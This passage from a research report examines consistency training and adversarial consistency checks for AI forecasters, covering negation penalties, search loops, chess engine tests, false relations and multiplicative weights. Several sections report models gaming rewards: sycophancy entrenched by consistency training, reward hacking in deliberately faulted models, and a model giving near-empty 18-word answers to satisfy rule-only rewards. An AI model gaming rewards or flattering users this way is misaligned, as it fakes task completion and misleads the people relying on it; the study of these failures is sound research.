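| Facts, anchor and penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The anchor alone removed more than half of the negation profit. This makes sense because a model that learns to give 1 to a true statement and 0 to its negation also learns that the two should sum to 1. Only the penalty reduced contradictions between formats. A consistency penalty can therefore teach a model something that scoring it against known answers does not, at least for the relation the penalty covers.

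Dragonevskiy also gives a theoretical reason to expect contradictions between formats. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts P and half from one who denies it. The first author writes formally 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives P a probability of 0.75 after a formal question and 0.25 after an informal one. A bettor who sells half a ticket on P at the higher price and buys half at the lower one earns 0.25 whether or not P is true. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already predicts it perfectly. Training has to compare the two answers to remove the contradiction.

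### How far the consistency spread

The penalty used only two questions at a time, so relations among three questions test whether its effect spread. In the experiment with the anchor, the mean profit from violations of transitivity was 0.0015, compared with 0.020 in the control and 0.0036 in the original model. The improvement appeared in all ten runs. Most of the difference from the control arose because the penalty prevented damage that training on facts otherwise caused. The gain over the original model is small because the original was already nearly consistent. Transitivity is also a loose condition. It requires only that F(X is higher than Z) be at least F(X is higher than Y) + F(Y is higher than Z) − 1, so a model that answers 50% to everything satisfies it.

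In the experiment without the anchor, the trained model did no better on conjunctions than the original model. The mean profit from conjunctions rose from about 0.07 to 0.118 in the control, so the penalty may have prevented some damage here too, but Dragonevskiy treats the change as noise.

Dragonevskiy had predicted from the ladder that training on two-question bets would not help with three-question ones. The results for conjunction fit that prediction, but those for transitivity do not. Dragonevskiy suggests that the effect depends on vocabulary instead of logical form, so that training on "higher than" and its negation makes other uses of "higher than" more consistent. Two kinds of relation are too few to test this idea.

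A model might also learn to recognise a particular phrase without learning negation. To check this, Dragonevskiy used Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, because the weights of the trained Qwen models no longer existed. Training had used a Russian phrase for "it is not the case that", and the test used one for "it is false that". With the new phrase, the median profit was 0.0052, against 0.126 in the control, so most of the gain carried over. But with the trained phrase it was 0.0000076, almost 700 times lower. In the Qwen models trained with the anchor alone, the profit was about the same for both phrases, at 0.118 and 0.128. The model trained with the penalty thus seems to have learned a general rule but also some dependence on wording, although this comparison is between two families of model.

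The medians understate how much a bettor could win, because a bettor who could choose the questions would bet on the inconsistent pairs. For Phi-3.5-mini with the trained phrase, the median profit was practically zero, but the mean was 0.076, down from 0.221 in the control. The largest possible profit from a pair is 0.5, so the mean would be 0.076 if 15% of the pairs were complete contradictions and the rest were perfectly consistent.

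At 7 billion parameters, the penalty and anchor together reduced the median negation profit to 0.000, but accuracy on facts fell to 51% in one run in four. This drop did not occur in four further runs with a weaker penalty or a stronger anchor.

A near-zero profit is hard to interpret at this model size, because Qwen2.5-7B already had both a near-zero profit and near-total certainty before this training. On the earlier scale of certainty, where 1 means that every answer is 0% or 100%, its tenth percentile ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, depending on the kind of question, so even its less confident answers were far from 50%. Accuracy alone would not reveal this problem. A model that gives only 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time has a worse Brier score (0.20) than one that puts 80% on the same answers (0.16), even though both can be perfectly consistent.

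These experiments provide the most direct evidence that training can remove a model's contradictions on new statements, and that it can do so by making the model uninformative. It is less clear how much of this applies to forecasting, because the training and test statements came from the same templates and concerned facts. The right answer about a fact may already have been in the model's pretraining data, but the outcome of a future event can't have been.

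### Keeping the stable errors

Consistency training in a broader sense rewards a model for answering similarly across repeated samples or different versions of a prompt, without involving probabilities. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods at the UK AI Security Institute. One method generates three answers and trains the model on the one it is most confident in. Another trains the model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue.

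They applied these methods to 108 models that they had deliberately given a fault. Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, became less common in 63% of 175 runs. Sycophancy, which here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, became less common in only 25% of 174 runs. The two methods that use misleading cues had the largest effects, on average reducing reward hacking by 55 and 49 percentage points but increasing sycophancy by 19 and 10 points.

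Africa and Mani suggest that the difference lies in how stable the faults are. Reward hacking takes many forms, while the sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement. Training a model to agree with itself tends to remove behaviour that varies and keep stable behaviour. As evidence, they found that a small and a large model's answers to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

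In a simpler control, a model was trained on its own most likely answer to each prompt, with no selection among answers. Reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs, but sycophancy hardly changed. Much of the drop in reward hacking therefore came from retraining on the model's own output, while the increase in sycophancy came from selecting or refining the answers.

The result also depended on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by about 20 points on average in Llama models without instruction training, but barely changed in the instruction-trained versions. The models in the main tests were already sycophantic, often even in their answers to neutral prompts, and the training reinforced this.

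The study did not measure forecasts, but a forecaster's errors can differ in the same way. Suppose a model overrates incumbents in every election, however the question is worded. Its answers agree with each other, so consistency training does not push it to change them. If the model overrates incumbents only under some wordings, its answers conflict, and training can detect the conflict. But training may still settle on the wrong answer if the model gives that answer more firmly.

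### Satisfying the rules with less content

Training on instruction following gives an example of a model meeting every tested condition while ignoring the task. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a public set of prompts with rules that a program can check, such as how often a word may appear. The reward depended only on whether the answer obeyed the rules, not on whether it addressed the request.

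After 180 steps, the reward had reached its maximum and the median answer length had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 it was 18 words. One prompt included a question about how many solutions an equation had and a requirement to use quotation marks nested three levels deep. The model replied with a rising series of numbers in quotation marks and received the full reward.

For comparison, Goldstein and colleagues trained the same model on LIFT-Train, their own set of writing tasks, where most of the reward depends on the content of the answer. The share of answers that scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words stayed at 0%, whereas it had reached 38% by the end of training under the rule-only reward. The two sets of tasks also differ in topic and format, but answers did not shrink in a version of LIFT-Train with prompts in IFTrain's format either.

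The model trained on rules alone improved by 16 points on a test with similar rules and lost 1.8 and 0.8 points on two outside tests. As with the NEGATION correction, the gain was large on what the method targeted but did not carry over to the rest. Like forecasts of 50%, the 18-word answers are an easy way to satisfy conditions that don't depend on the question's content. In both cases, a reward for content was part of the remedy. But the LIFT rules apply to one answer at a time, while consistency checks compare several, so a consistency reward might be harder to satisfy this way.

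### Becoming more consistent without a consistency reward

Training on outcomes can also make a model more consistent when the reward includes no term for consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions that language models had written from news articles, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A typical news question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gave an answer and a probability *q* that the answer was right.

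The reward for these open-ended questions had two parts. One was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other was a form of the Brier score, equal to 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one.

Chandak and colleagues then tested the model on the consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues had released for events up to 2028. Violations were 44% lower than before training on the logarithmic score and 19% lower on the statistical score. Part of this difference arises because, for small contradictions, the logarithmic score grows with the square of the gap between forecasts, while the statistical score grows in proportion to the gap. If every gap shrank by 19%, the logarithmic score would fall by about 34%.

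This is better evidence of a link between accuracy and consistency than the earlier correlations between different models, because here the same model became more accurate and more consistent after training on outcomes. It does not show that consistency training would make a model more accurate. The violation scores may also have fallen simply because the model learned to give less extreme forecasts. Both scores penalise a gap of the same size more heavily near 0 and 1, so less extreme forecasts can lower them even if the gaps stay the same.

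The experiment also shows that an outcome reward can favor honest probabilities and still give a model little reason to look for an answer. When Chandak and colleagues used only the Brier part of their reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its attempts. Adding the reward for correct answers reduced that to about 4%. Suppose the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, and the model reports 10% confidence. The Brier part is 0.19 if the guess is right and −0.01 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0, so the model gains almost nothing by guessing. The reward for correct answers adds 0.1 to the average score for guessing, which makes the guess worthwhile.

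Chandak and colleagues did not train a version with a consistency reward, so their results don't show whether one would have reduced the violations further or how it would have affected accuracy. Dragonevskiy's comparison of the anchor with and without the penalty comes closest to testing this, but it used template statements about facts. A similar comparison on questions about future events would show whether a consistency reward adds anything to training on outcomes.

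## Searching for questions a forecaster will answer inconsistently

Training a forecaster on a fixed list of relations limits the search for contradictions to those relations. A bettor looking for profit would also search outside the list. A checker can do the same with an adversarial generator, which is a search procedure or model rewarded for finding valid tuples on which the forecaster is inconsistent.

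To defend against gaming, Paleka and colleagues propose that an adversarial agent write checks it expects the forecaster to do badly on. Andrews similarly proposes that a second model suggest new problems after seeing the penalties from earlier ones. The problems don't have to be a random sample, because a coherent forecaster must pass the checks on every set of events.

### The search loop

Each round of the search has five steps:

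1. The generator proposes a tuple, such as P, Q and "P and Q", and names the relation that should hold.
2. A verifier confirms that the relation really holds, or rejects the tuple.
3. The forecaster answers each question in a separate session.
4. The checker scores the violation.
5. The generator receives the score and uses it to choose its next proposals.

The checker of Paleka and colleagues already does the first four steps, and adding the fifth turns it into a search. Suppose a generator starts with three AND tuples. Two combine election results and score 0.001 and 0.002. The third combines a flood with the dam failure that causes it and scores 0.05. The generator then writes ten more tuples about disasters with detailed causes, keeps the ones with the highest scores and writes variations of them.

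This saves work only if contradictions cluster, so that tuples similar to a bad one are more likely to be bad. If one tuple in 10,000 is bad and the bad ones have nothing in common, the scores don't help the generator find them, and it needs about 10,000 attempts on average, as a random sampler would. A search also loses the bounds that random sampling provides, because the share of bad tuples among those it finds is a poor guide to their share among all tuples.

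### Rotating a chessboard

Fluri and colleagues ran such a search in 2023 on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any human. Leela evaluates a position with a number from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Nobody knows the right number for most positions, but some pairs of positions must have the same one. If a position has no pawns, which move in only one direction, and no castling rights, which depend on where the king and rook started, then rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game. In one example, doing so changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by 69 percentage points.

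The random search generated positions with eight pieces, the same four for each side, and compared Leela's evaluations before and after transforming the board. The adversarial version was a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random positions and scored each by the difference between Leela's evaluations of the position and of the same position rotated by 180°. It selected high-scoring positions, paired them at random and exchanged pieces between them, for example swapping one board's knights for the other's bishops. It then made one small random change to each board: moving a piece to an empty square, playing a legal move without a capture, flipping or rotating the board, switching the player to move, or replacing one type of piece for both sides. After 20 generations, or earlier if the search met a stopping rule, it started again with new random positions.

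Both searches covered 50,000 positions, with Leela running at a strong setting of 1,600 search steps per evaluation. The table shows the share of positions on which the two evaluations differed by more than each threshold. Fluri and colleagues ran the genetic search three times.

| Difference in evaluation | Random search | Genetic search, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
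| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| Above 1.0 | 0% | 0% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Fluri and colleagues report that the genetic search found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. That figure comes from the first run, where the failure rates were 0.09% and 0.01%, or about 45 and 5 positions. With so few failures the ratio is imprecise, and in the second run it was closer to twenty. But all three runs of the genetic search found at least twice as many failures as random sampling at every threshold from 0.25 to 0.75.

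At the lowest threshold, the genetic search found fewer failures than random sampling, possibly because it measured only the 180° rotation, whereas the paper's main random test took the largest difference over seven transformations. The 45 positions may also contain fewer than 45 separate weaknesses, because many could descend from the same few boards. Unless populations stopped early, 50,000 positions were enough for only two or three populations.

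Guided search matters more as a model improves, because the model's failures become rarer. In another test, Fluri and colleagues let Leela play its own recommended move and checked whether its evaluation stayed about the same. When Leela used one search step per evaluation, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.25 on 11.2% of positions, so a random sampler would need about nine positions to find one failure. With 3,200 steps, they differed by that much on only 0.03% of positions, and the sampler would need more than 3,000.

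The search is easier in chess than in forecasting. A program can rotate a board exactly and with almost no computation, so the second step of the loop needs no judgment, and every position the algorithm generates has a valid partner, however strange the position looks. Small changes to a board also tend to change the problem only slightly, which helps guide the search. In forecasting, a small change to a question, such as a different date, can break its relation to the other questions in the tuple.

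### Choosing which fact to reword

Fluri and colleagues also tested legal judgments. They trained a classifier to predict from the written facts of a case whether the European Convention on Human Rights had been violated. They then reworded one fact in each of 500 cases and ran the classifier again. When they chose the fact at random, the classifier changed its verdict only in cases where its original prediction was close to 50%.

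They then reworded the fact that got the most weight in the classifier's last attention layer. Attention layers are the parts of the network that determine how much each input counts. The rewording reversed the verdict in 50% of the cases where the classifier had not predicted a violation, and in 7% of the cases where it had. This targeted test did not require repeated rounds of search, but it did require access to the model's internals. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the new versions, and the researchers had to check by hand that each one still meant the same thing.

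Bail decisions didn't require this work because each suspect's record was a short list of fields. Adding a prior crime, or changing a misdemeanor to a felony, necessarily makes a record worse. For 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail but granted it when the same person had a worse record. These cases turned up without any adversarial search.

### A bettor that learned which bets were real

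Dragonevskiy trained an adversary against a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The earlier bettor used a formula to find the best bet, but this adversary was a small neural network that divided a budget of 1 among eight bets in each round. Four bets were genuine, and the other four were decoys that paired statements as if they were related when they were not, such as a statement and the negation of an unrelated one. Either statement in a decoy can be true or false regardless of the other, so no combination of bets on them guarantees a profit.

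The network's input did not identify the decoys. It consisted of the language model's probabilities and some surface features, such as whether a statement contained a negation, how many words the two statements shared, and whether they were in the same format. The network learned from the guaranteed profit its bets earned. At first it placed about half its budget on genuine bets, as expected by chance. By the end it placed 75% there, with a range of 70% to 79% over four runs.

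The language model trained at the same time to reduce the bettor's profit. The table compares the result with the earlier experiments. The control trained only on facts.

| | Untrained model | Control | Exact bettor | Learned bettor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 | 0.000 |
| Mean profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% | 83.6% |
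| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% | 73.5% |

The learned bettor removed contradictions as effectively as the exact bettor, and accuracy on facts hardly changed. But on questions that require a chain of comparisons, the model did no better than before any training, and its accuracy varied by about 10 percentage points between runs. Dragonevskiy attributes this to the instability of training two networks against each other and expects better tuning to help. It is hard to tell from only four runs how much such training would usually reduce accuracy.

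Dragonevskiy concludes that an adversary can find the bets worth making without being told which are valid. The network's input did not include that information, but its reward depended on it, because the program that wrote the bets kept track of which were genuine and gave no reward for decoys. Repeating the experiment with ordinary forecasting questions would first require knowing which relations between them were real. The decoys were also fairly easy to recognize, because a statement shares few words with the negation of an unrelated one. A false negation that changed only the deadline slightly would be harder to recognize, because it would share nearly all of the statement's words.

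The network also chose among bets that a program supplied rather than writing its own questions, so it covered only part of the search loop. Dragonevskiy leaves bets on free text for later work.

### A false relation that punishes a correct forecaster

When a language model writes the questions, its easiest way to earn a high score may be to get the logic wrong. For example, Paleka and colleagues print a question about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars. The title gives the deadline as before 2030, but the detailed resolution criteria count any landing up to 31 December 2030. Suppose a model uses only the title to write the intended negation, "Will SpaceX fail to land people on Mars before 1 January 2030?" If the first landing takes place during 2030, both questions resolve to yes.

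Suppose the real chance of a first landing is 1% before 2030 and 9% during 2030. An accurate forecaster gives 10% to the first question and 99% to the second, which add up to 109%. A checker that mistakenly treats the two questions as opposites requires the answers to add up to 100%, so it reports that a bettor could guarantee a profit by selling half a ticket on each.

| First landing | Chance | First question | Second question | Bettor's result |
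|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 1% | Yes | No | +0.045 |
| During 2030 | 9% | Yes | Yes | −0.455 |
| Later or never | 90% | No | Yes | +0.045 |

The bettor's average result is 0.91 × 0.045 − 0.09 × 0.455 = 0, as expected for bets at correct prices. But the logarithmic violation score is about 0.05, five times the threshold for failing. If the forecaster trained on this tuple, it would learn to move away from the true probabilities, for example to 5.5% and 94.5%.

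A careful person can miss such errors too. One set of paraphrases in Fluri and colleagues' paper is about an armed conflict between the United States and China. One version requires at least 100 deaths and another at least 100 casualties, a word that often includes the wounded, so a forecaster could reasonably give the second a higher probability. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and acknowledge that some unsound ones may have got through.

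As a forecaster becomes more consistent, false relations make up a larger share of the violations a search finds. Suppose a verifier approves 10,000 tuples of questions, but the claimed relation is false for 1% of them, and each of those looks like a violation. If the forecaster contradicts itself on 20% of the valid tuples, there are 1,980 real violations and 100 false ones. If it contradicts itself on only 0.1% of the valid tuples, there are about 10 real violations and still 100 false ones. If it is perfectly coherent, only the false tuples score above zero, so a generator that maximizes its score will search for them.

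The relation can also fail if the text around the questions differs. If the prompt for P includes a news headline and the prompt for not-P does not, the forecaster has different information for each question, so its answers need not add up to 100%. Andrews recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. A generator that can edit prompts would have to make the same edit to the prompt for every question in a tuple.

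### Valid tuples that teach little

Some logically related questions are ambiguous. Suppose the question is whether a company will make a profit in 2027, and it is unclear whether 2027 means the calendar year or the company's financial year. A forecaster might think the chance is 70% on the first reading and 40% on the second. If it uses the first reading for the question and the second for the negation, it answers 70% and 60%. Each answer is sensible on its own, but they add up to 130%. The inconsistency is in how the forecaster reads the question, so training it on more tuples like this one would not improve its understanding of the company.

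A generator could find real contradictions by producing absurd questions, such as ones that combine ten unrelated events, but those contradictions may be of little use to someone who wants reliable forecasts of elections. The logarithmic score is strictest near 0 and 1, so a generator that maximizes it will also tend to produce questions about very unlikely events. A forecaster that gives 0.1% to an event and 98% to its negation fails the check, although the total is only 1.9 percentage points short of 100%.

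Randomness can also produce misleading finds. If a model's answers vary between runs, the worst violation among 1,000 tuples will be partly due to chance. Fluri and colleagues avoided this with Leela by making the engine almost fully deterministic. For language models, they asked the same forecasting question four times and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations in their paraphrase test. Randomness could explain more of the violations found by a search, because a search selects the worst cases and that test did not. Asking the questions in each high-scoring tuple a second time would remove many of these chance finds with few extra queries.

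A search may find faults in the checker instead of the forecaster. Dragonevskiy read the models' probabilities from the first piece of text in each answer, and this went wrong three times. In one case, a Cyrillic letter used as an answer option matched the beginning of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers. The filter meant to catch bad readings missed all three faults, but bets between different question formats exposed them because the recorded answers disagreed. This helped with debugging, but a generator would have received a large reward for finding more of these errors, and a model trained on them would have been penalized for contradictions it hadn't made.

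Finally, a generator can keep exploiting one real weakness. In tests by Fluri and colleagues, many of GPT-3.5-turbo's largest negation errors occurred because the model overlooked the word "not", or interpreted the question correctly but then reported the probability of the original event. A generator that found this weakness could score highly with thousands of negations about different subjects and never try a conditional question. Similarly, a search against Qwen2.5-7B might produce only questions about mountains and rivers, the subjects on which that model contradicts itself most.

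### Building the relation in

The safest remedy for false relations is to define how the events are logically related before writing the questions. Andrews suggests starting from a list of possible outcomes and defining each event as a group of them, so that every relation among the events is known. Andrews and Sarkar built their stock questions this way. Each is about whether a return "falls in" or "does not fall in" a stated range, and no verifier has to read the questions.

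For returns several years ahead, Andrews and Sarkar told the model to assume the stock would still be listed. Without that instruction, a forecaster could reasonably assign the four ranges probabilities that total less than 100%, because a company that no longer exists has no return.

The main drawback is a lack of variety. A generator confined to stock returns can search over companies, dates, combinations of ranges and irrelevant remarks in the prompt, but it can't reveal that a model contradicts itself about elections. A generator could combine any two base questions with a template that copies both in full and asks whether both will resolve to yes. Paleka and colleagues considered this and decided against it because such an unnatural format might make a language model behave differently. Instead, they had a model write a single set of resolution criteria for each compound question, and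 they note that only the newest models of the time could do this well.

### Verifying what a model writes

The alternative is to let a model write questions freely and then filter them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, by Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), offers evidence on how well this works. They trained a model to reconcile contradictory forecasts, which required many related questions. For each base question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a negation, a chain of events in which each implies the next, and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. A second model checked the logic.

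| Relation | Groups written | Groups approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1,581 | 1,580 | 0.1% |
| Chain of implications | 1,587 | 1,562 | 1.6% |
| Exactly one of several | 404 | 369 | 8.7% |

Yuan and colleagues then read 50 approved groups of each kind and found no errors. This is good evidence that current models can write valid groups, and that errors are more common when more questions have to fit together. But finding no errors in 50 groups only shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5.82% of the approved groups of that kind are false, which would still allow about 90 false groups among the negations.

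The bound also applies only to tuples like the sampled ones, which no adversary had chosen. A generator that learns from its scores will repeat whatever mistakes the judge fails to catch. A judge that wrongly approves one random tuple in 1,000 could therefore approve most of the false tuples that such a generator proposes. Penalizing the generator for each rejected tuple would discourage only the errors the judge catches.

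Filtering can also be wasteful. Paleka and colleagues collected more than 500 real questions from forecasting sites, and only 242 passed their checks for clarity and precision. Filtering also removes candidates in other kinds of test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a generator that altered 100 problems in various ways to test whether language models still solved them. Automatic checks tested, among other things, whether the important quantities were unchanged and, for several kinds of alteration, whether the meaning was the same. They accepted 4,473 of 5,673 altered versions, or 79%.

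*Generate-Then-Validate* (2025) used small language models to write multiple-choice questions for a school course in environmental science. Of 8,200 questions, 6,043 had a usable format. Of those, 3,426 also had an answer the model was confident enough in, and 3,205 of these matched the intended topic. At that rate, a developer would generate about two and a half questions for each one kept. A model can easily write more questions, so throwing candidates away matters less than keeping faulty ones.

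### Diversity and human review

A developer could stop a generator from repeating itself by reducing the reward for tuples that resemble earlier ones. For example, the reward could be the violation score divided by the number of similar tuples found so far, including the new one. If the forecaster overlooks the "not" in a series of negations, each with a violation score of 0.05, the reward is 0.05 for the first but only 0.005 for the tenth. A new kind of contradiction with a violation score of 0.01 would then bring twice the reward of that tenth negation.

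Deciding which questions count as similar is hard. Paleka and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their generated questions by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This method would treat a negation about football and one about inflation as different, even if the forecaster got both wrong by misreading "not". Grouping tuples by relation would catch that repetition but might miss another, such as a weakness on questions about rivers that appears in several relations. Rewarding diversity also directs some of the search to areas where the forecaster makes few errors. It can encourage absurd questions too, because they are so unlike earlier ones.

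Human reviewers can catch false relations, ambiguity and absurdity at once, but they are slow. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of approved tuples are false, they would have to read about 3,000 random ones without finding an error. At two minutes each, this would take 100 hours, and they would have to start again whenever the generator changed its methods. Reading only the 200 highest-scoring tuples from each round would take less than seven hours. This would cover the tuples that most influence training and are most likely to contain false relations, but it would not establish an error rate for the rest.

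Fluri and colleagues expect this kind of review to become more important. Their tests mostly used relations that always hold, so nearly every violation was a real error, but the tests probably missed other errors. They suggest that as models improve and errors become rarer, testers could use less certain relations to find more possible errors and have humans or trustworthy models examine each one.

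## Whether a growing checker can keep pace with training

A developer can add every valid tuple a search finds to the checker, train the forecaster on the larger set, and search again. Dragonevskiy proposes a version in which the bettor starts with bets on two questions and moves to larger groups, but the experiments used only two-question bets in training. Whether such a checker keeps pace with training depends on what we want from it.

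We might only want the checker to keep finding violations as long as any exist. That is possible, but each violation becomes harder to find as the forecaster improves, and a search may find nothing because it is stuck, even though violations remain.

We might also want training on the violations found so far to reduce violations on relations the checker has not tested. This is guaranteed for relations that follow from tested ones in a few steps. For other relations, the experimental results are mixed.

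Finally, a growing checker can't by itself make the forecaster informed, because a forecaster that answers every question from the same imagined scenario satisfies every valid relation the checker could add.

### Raising the weight of violated relations

The most favourable theory treats training as a repeated game over a list of N relations, each with a weight. In every round, the forecaster answers the questions and tries to keep the weighted average violation low. The checker then scores all N relations. It multiplies each weight by e^(η × violation), where η is a small positive number, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This is the multiplicative weights rule, which *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (2022) states in terms of losses instead of violations. If η is 2 and three equally weighted relations have violations of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, their new weights are 45%, 30% and 25%.

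Because the weights grow exponentially, the checker needs few rounds even for a long list. For example, 1,000 base questions form 166,167,000 triples. Suppose the checker tests one relation per triple, measures violations by guaranteed profit, and uses η = 0.2. If a triple has a violation of 0.5 in every round, its weight grows by a factor of e^0.1 per round relative to a triple with no violations. After about 190 rounds, its relative weight has grown 166 million-fold, and the forecaster can't keep the weighted average low without correcting that triple.

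*Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (2016) credits Freund and Schapire (1999) with the proof that this rule works against any opponent. In a standard version of the bound for N relations, ln N/(2ε²) rounds are enough to bring every relation's average violation within ε of the weighted average the forecaster achieved. With 166,167,000 relations and a tolerance of 0.05, this is 18.93/0.005, or about 3,800 rounds. The constant depends on the proof, and the version in *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* gives about 30,000 rounds. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) uses a bound of the same order to find small distortions of an input that mislead several classifiers at once.

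Doubling the list adds only about 140 rounds, but a stricter tolerance requires many more. A guaranteed profit of 0.05 is 25 times the average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B on stock returns. With the tolerance set to that average, 0.002, the formula gives 2.4 million rounds.

The result also depends on four assumptions, which real training is unlikely to meet.

The theory applies to a checker that changes how much weight it gives each relation on a list fixed in advance, not to one that discovers new relations. If the checker adds a relation in round 3,000, the average still includes all the forecasts made before that relation was tested. Starting with a complete list would require only about 139,000 rounds of training, even for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups that can be formed from 1,000 questions. But no checker could score that many groups, and finding the worst one without scoring them all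 is a hard problem in general.

The checker has to score every relation in every round, which for the list of triples means about 630 billion scores over 3,800 rounds. If it scores only one relation per round, the number of rounds can grow in proportion to N instead of the logarithm of N.

The forecaster must nearly satisfy each round's weighted mixture. Coherent forecasts would, but training may not produce them. If training leaves a weighted average violation of 0.1, the guarantee for a single relation weakens from 0.05 to 0.15.

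Finally, the guarantee applies to forecasts averaged over all rounds. *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* points out that play from one round to the next can move away from the balanced solution, as it may in rock-paper-scissors. A developer would normally release the last version of a model, which has no such guarantee. To get the guarantee, the developer would have to keep all 3,800 versions and average their answers.

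As Dragonevskiy notes, an average of coherent forecasts is coherent for ordinary events but can be incoherent for conditional ones. Suppose one version gives 0.8 to P, 0.8 to "Q given P" and 0.64 to "P and Q", while another gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.04. Both satisfy COND, but their averages of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.34 do not, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.34.

A forecaster can also win this game without learning anything. If the list contains only relations that join separate base questions with "not", "and", "or" and "given", the fair-coin rule violates none of them in the first round, so all the weights stay equal and nothing changes over 3,800 rounds.

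### Errors that add up along a chain

The game offers no guarantee for relations outside the list, but logic sometimes limits how far forecasts can violate them. Dragonevskiy extends a theorem by Adams (1975) to forecasts that satisfy each step of an argument only approximately. If forecasts violate each of the *n* steps in a chain by at most δ, they violate the relation between its first and last statements by at most *n* × δ.

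For example, a company that survives until 2037 must also survive until 2036, and so on back to 2027. Suppose a checker tests all ten pairs of neighbouring years and finds that the later year's forecast never exceeds the earlier year's by more than 0.01. The forecast for 2037 can then exceed the forecast for 2027 by at most 0.1, although the checker never compared the two. If each step also relied on a separate fact that the forecaster considered 99% likely, the limit would be 0.2.

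A checker can therefore cover long chains by testing short steps strictly, as long as it tests every step. This doesn't help with the parity statements, where the intermediate steps are themselves questions about hundreds of events. The theorem also doesn't show what happens to untested steps when a model trains on only a sample of the steps. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, training on two-question relations improved transitivity but left conjunctions about as inconsistent as before.

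### Logical induction, a checker that grows without end

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements without a fixed list of checks. As in de Finetti's betting test, each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Every day, programs called traders bet at these prices, while a separate process, such as a theorem prover, publishes more proved statements. The algorithm is meant to set prices so that no trader that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A trader's profit counts only if it holds under the truth values that the published proofs still allow.

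The algorithm adds traders from a list of every possible program paired with every possible time limit, so each efficient betting strategy appears somewhere. On day *n*, the first *n* traders take part. A budgeting step scales down their bets so that none can lose more than its budget. The algorithm then combines all the bets into those of a single firm, weighting trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars by 2^(−*k*−*b*). The tenth trader, for example, has a weight of 1/8,192 when its budget is $3.

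The algorithm sets prices after working out how the firm would respond to them. In principle, it raises the price of anything the firm would buy and lowers the price of anything the firm would sell, until no price needs to change. Because traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. At these prices, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit.

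One possible trader buys both P and not-P when their prices total less than $1, sells both when they total more, and trades less as the total approaches $1. If no other trader bets on these statements, this trader stops when the total is exactly $1. It has removed a contradiction without any information about whether P is true. In practice the algorithm finds approximate prices, at which the firm can earn at most 2^(−*n*) dollars on day *n*, or less than $1 in total.

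In the limit, this endless checker succeeds completely. Every price settles, because if one kept swinging, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. The final prices are coherent, meaning that provable statements get 1, disprovable ones get 0, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive statements is true equals the sum of their probabilities. This covers all relations, including those that no trader had yet bet on by a given day.

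The prices also become informed about mathematics, but the information comes from the theorem prover, which keeps publishing true statements. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the statements could instead describe the pixels of a webcam image. The algorithm would then learn to predict the image from observed facts. In both cases the published facts serve as an outcome anchor.

None of this gives a useful deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a day after which its price will stay close to 1. Such a program could also be used to identify unprovable statements, because their prices settle below 1 and would eventually be too low after a calculated deadline. That would give a way to decide whether any statement is provable, which no program can do in general.

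The criterion also allows any prices on a finite number of days, so a market could have contradictory prices on every question for a million days and still satisfy it.

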